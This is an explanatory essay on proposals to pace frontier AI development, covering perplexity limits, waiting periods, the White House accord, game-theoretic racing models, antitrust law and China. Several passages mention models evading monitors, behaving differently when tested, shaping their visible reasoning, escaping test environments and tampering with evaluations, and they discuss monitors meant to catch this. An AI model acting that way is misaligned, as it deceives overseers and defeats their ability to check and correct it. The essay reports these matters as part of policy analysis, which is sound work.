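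The third drawback he gives is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to cause misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In its automated tests, models with larger-scale pretraining also showed less misalignment. Kaplan cautions that these models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, so the improvement may be partly an illusion. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that Anthropic also worries developers could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train, then jump ahead once it lifted.

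The problem of comparing companies is partly solvable. Losses can be converted from per token to per character, so if one company's tokens average four characters and another's five, losses of 0.8 and 1.0 per token both equal 0.2 per character. An independent body could also test every model on the same secret text, but this wouldn't fully correct for differences in training data, since a model trained mostly on code will predict code well whatever its general ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, for now, outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

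Larsen and colleagues conclude that even a simple limit, under which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for the next few months, would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing. They think it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. It also has an advantage over limits on computing power, because developers keep learning to get better results with less of it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

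Kaplan would track perplexity, ability after all training, skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to cheat on four measures than on one. But companies would also have more to disagree about, and somebody would have to decide what happens when a model exceeds one limit but not the others.

### Where to stop, and when to go on

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, which would be a natural place to stop. But he admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so any threshold is partly a guess.

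The condition for continuing is even vaguer. Pachocki suggests that developers wait for a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He did not define the milestone, explain how to measure it or say who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A company impatient to continue could easily convince itself that its new monitor was good enough.

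Monitoring is still a sensible first condition. Kaplan acknowledges that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning showed. But he thinks developers can catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen separate monitoring models as the main models grow. Developers could make this a definite condition by having outsiders hide a known number of simulated incidents in a model's records and requiring the monitor to find nearly all of them. This would be a weaker test of whether the monitor could catch behaviour that nobody had thought to simulate.

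### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's speed limit avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require a scale for measuring capability. After finishing a model that advances the frontier, a developer would have to wait before using it for research on a successor. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait itself, with exceptions for alignment, security and other safety work.

Research doesn't stop during the wait, because staff can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

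w(1 − 1/k) days,

provided that the remaining work would take at least that long with the old model.

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait slows research only slightly while each model is only slightly more useful to researchers than the last. It slows research more as self-improvement becomes stronger, as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement should. But Anthropic thought in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, even compared with having no AI, so its 14-day wait probably delays each successor by less than a week.

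The pause before a new model is put to use may have value beyond the delay itself, because it gives evaluators time to look for misalignment before the model helps to design, train or test the next one. A company could still weaken the rule by deciding that a new model doesn't advance the frontier, or by labelling capability research as safety research. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety research.

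### Restraint that outsiders can check

By December, both leading companies had slowed some of their work without an agreement. OpenAI said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September but did not say for how long. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft.

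Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Nobody outside saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The company had also told investors on October 26 that it had "recently" put off training a new base model for more than a month. The later announcement presented much the same decision as a contribution to safety. Tech Trenches still believes that the delay was real, since a false statement in a share prospectus can have legal consequences. Investors may not have seen the delay as costly, since Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% that morning, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

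Embedded evaluators could address much of this criticism. Amodei wants them to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a training run had started, or whether researchers were using a new model during its 14 days. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

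Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't send them away. An evaluator invited by a company can find that it has broken a promise, but needs either permission to publish the finding or a regulator to report it to. Verification also has to cover every close competitor. If evaluators work only in the two most cooperative companies, those companies still won't know what their other competitors are doing.

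### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page text has four layers, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

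1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external teams and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

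None of the four layers limits the pace of development. The signatories set no ceiling on capability, no minimum time for testing and no waiting period between models. Their promise to fix problems comes closest, because a company that took it seriously might have to delay a model to fix a problem. But they set no deadline for repairs, and the text doesn't require a company to stop training in the meantime.

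The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they named no common auditor or testing method, so each of the six companies could pass a different audit. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and Altman has suggested that this work could include a discussion of perplexity. The accord is therefore more useful for negotiating a limit than for imposing one.

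### When rivals keep to an agreement

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were then working with OpenAI, sets out five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate. These are trusting others to cooperate (high trust), gaining more when everyone cooperates (shared upside), losing less from cooperating alone (low exposure), gaining less from exploiting others' cooperation (low advantage), and losing more when nobody cooperates (shared downside).

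The earlier stag hunt between two countries shows how the five conditions work together. Each country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other is racing is at most one third. High trust means a low estimate of that chance, and each of the other four conditions raises the threshold.

| Change of one point | New payoffs (both hold back, race alone, both race, hold back alone) | Highest acceptable chance that the rival races |
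|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| Shared upside | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/2 |

Developers therefore don't need complete trust if they can improve the payoffs. A six-week delay exposes a company to less risk than a year's pause. A fine for breaking the limit reduces the advantage of cheating, and embedded evaluators build trust and make it more likely that a company that cheats will be fined. The size of the fine needed depends on the chance of being caught. If that chance is 10%, the fine has to exceed ten times what the company would gain by cheating. If evaluators raise it to 50%, a fine of just over twice the gain is enough.

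Hidden capabilities weaken trust most directly. In 2026, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied this with a model of two firms that share the risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. According to Gan's summary, the firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

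Developers could hide a lot of their progress, because they don't release every model they build. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November one was significantly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. OpenAI's curve also includes an unreleased November model. By publishing these points, the two companies made their restraint a little easier to judge. A limit that applied only to released models would miss the unreleased systems that could help build a successor.

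### How much a common rule could achieve

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the difference between slowing down alone and slowing down together. In its model, three identical companies compete during a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

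Faster companies reach AGI sooner but have learned less about safety by then. Using a powerful model is dangerous, and so is training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins them all. If no catastrophe happens, they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept it. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risk over the whole takeoff. If all companies waited a month, each would lose only that month's interest on its future earnings, at a rate, *r*, that Gan sets at 0.25% a month. Under a common rule, they should therefore slow down as long as another month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

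A company that waits alone also loses ground to its rivals, and it reduces only its own share of the danger. With *N* companies, it waits only if a month is worth at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three companies, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A month has to be 33 times as valuable before a racing company will accept it.

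| What the companies do | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| All follow a common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow the common rule that is best for them jointly | 69 months | 6% |
| One follows that rule while the other two respond | Not the same for all | 57% |

If one company slowed down alone, it would achieve 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. The share is close to one third because Gan attributes a third of the danger to each company. The risk would still fall to about 61%, but the careful company's chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred, so it is unlikely to slow down alone. The benefit would also be smaller if two racing companies were just as dangerous as three.

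Gan then applies the model to the accord, which leaves every company free to choose its speed. Each company still gains as much as before by hurrying, so the race doesn't slow. Audits could still help by making companies do more safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would offset some of the benefit by putting 75% of their computing power into capabilities instead of 50%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

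These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't predictions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would put half of their computing power into capabilities, so the model isn't evidence that real companies race this hard. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a racing company accepts a month that is worth 1.7%, and the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. The rule still helps in that case, but there is much less to gain. The method also fails for a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then leads companies to the assumed speed.

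In the model, if every company immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the common limit. In practice, companies would keep some research secret and publish the rest late, and foreign rivals could also read what they published.

### Competition law

Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, which exists partly to stop companies from restricting supply to protect their profits. Amodei says some useful forms of pacing are "legally challenging" and will need the government's help. Gan cites a law firm, Crowell & Moring, which says even the regular meetings in the accord may raise antitrust concerns.

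Price-fixing is illegal in itself under American law, but for qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting, Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason", under which courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks this distinction supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. A slower race could leave more computing power for customers, but it would also delay better products, and the model doesn't include the prices needed to compare these effects.

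Companies could reduce the legal risk by each adopting a limit separately, which is how Kaplan understands Pachocki's proposal. But if each adopts it only because the others have, a court may suspect an agreement, and if they act independently, none can rely on the others to keep to it. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid this dilemma, since obeying it is not a conspiracy.

### Trump and Congress

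The accord followed suggestions from technology leaders that developers slow down, but Trump gave them audits instead. Hindustan Times reported that he still supported rapid AI development and more data centres, though he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee safety. Without his support, government help with pacing would have to come from Congress, whose bills he could veto.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Only the draft SAFE AI Act deals directly with pace. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's main scenario. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which could delay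 a product without slowing the research behind it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

Amodei also thinks a company that obeys a federal AI law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness, and Zvi agrees. Liability adds a cost that no regulator has to impose, but it applies only after the harm, so it would be a poor deterrent against a disaster that left nobody to sue.

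### China's likely response

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China's speed depends partly on America's, contrary to the usual objection that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes benefit from leaks or theft. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely.

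If American companies held each finished model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen. This isn't pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the American companies. Direct limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of America's lead, but probably not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its computers loses less ground than one might expect. Similarly, in Gan's model, the takeoff lasts 22 months instead of 18 if companies halve the share they spend on capabilities.

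America could delay by four months and still keep part of a six- or seven-month lead. It could delay by a year without losing the lead only if it also stopped China from following so closely, and the 51-month delay under Gan's best common rule would be too long even then. So America could probably slow down somewhat by itself, but slowing down for several years would need China's agreement. These are one analyst's estimates, and they would be too optimistic if Chinese developers could steal unreleased models.

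Zvi reports that Amodei supports three bills to restrain China and wants to keep export controls while the US and China negotiate. Amodei also welcomed a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials could use it to warn each other about a system that had escaped control, and perhaps to show that an accident wasn't an attack. The hotline doesn't measure or limit anyone's AI capabilities, so it could affect the pace of development only by giving the two governments a first channel for discussing those capabilities.

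### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics suspect leading companies want to slow the race to keep their lead. How much an agreement would protect that lead depends on its design. Suppose one company is four months ahead. If every company has to wait 90 days after each new model, the leader stays about four months ahead. Under a shared ceiling on capability, the leader reaches the ceiling first and has to stop. If the condition for continuing takes six months to meet, its rival reaches the ceiling after four, and both resume from the same level.

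OpenAI's evolving limits would therefore tend to shrink a developer's lead, while Amodei's waiting period would tend to preserve it. Anthropic had the strongest public model for much of November, so it may have found its own proposal more attractive for this reason. That possible motive doesn't weaken Kaplan's evidence against perplexity, since anyone can check that o3 outperformed GPT-4.5.

Newer companies have a different reason to worry, because auditors, evaluators and monitoring cost a small developer roughly as much as a large one, and the small developer has less revenue to pay for them. Lawmakers could limit this burden by applying the rules only to developers whose models are near the frontier. A start-up would then face the rules only when it came close enough to the frontier to add to the race.
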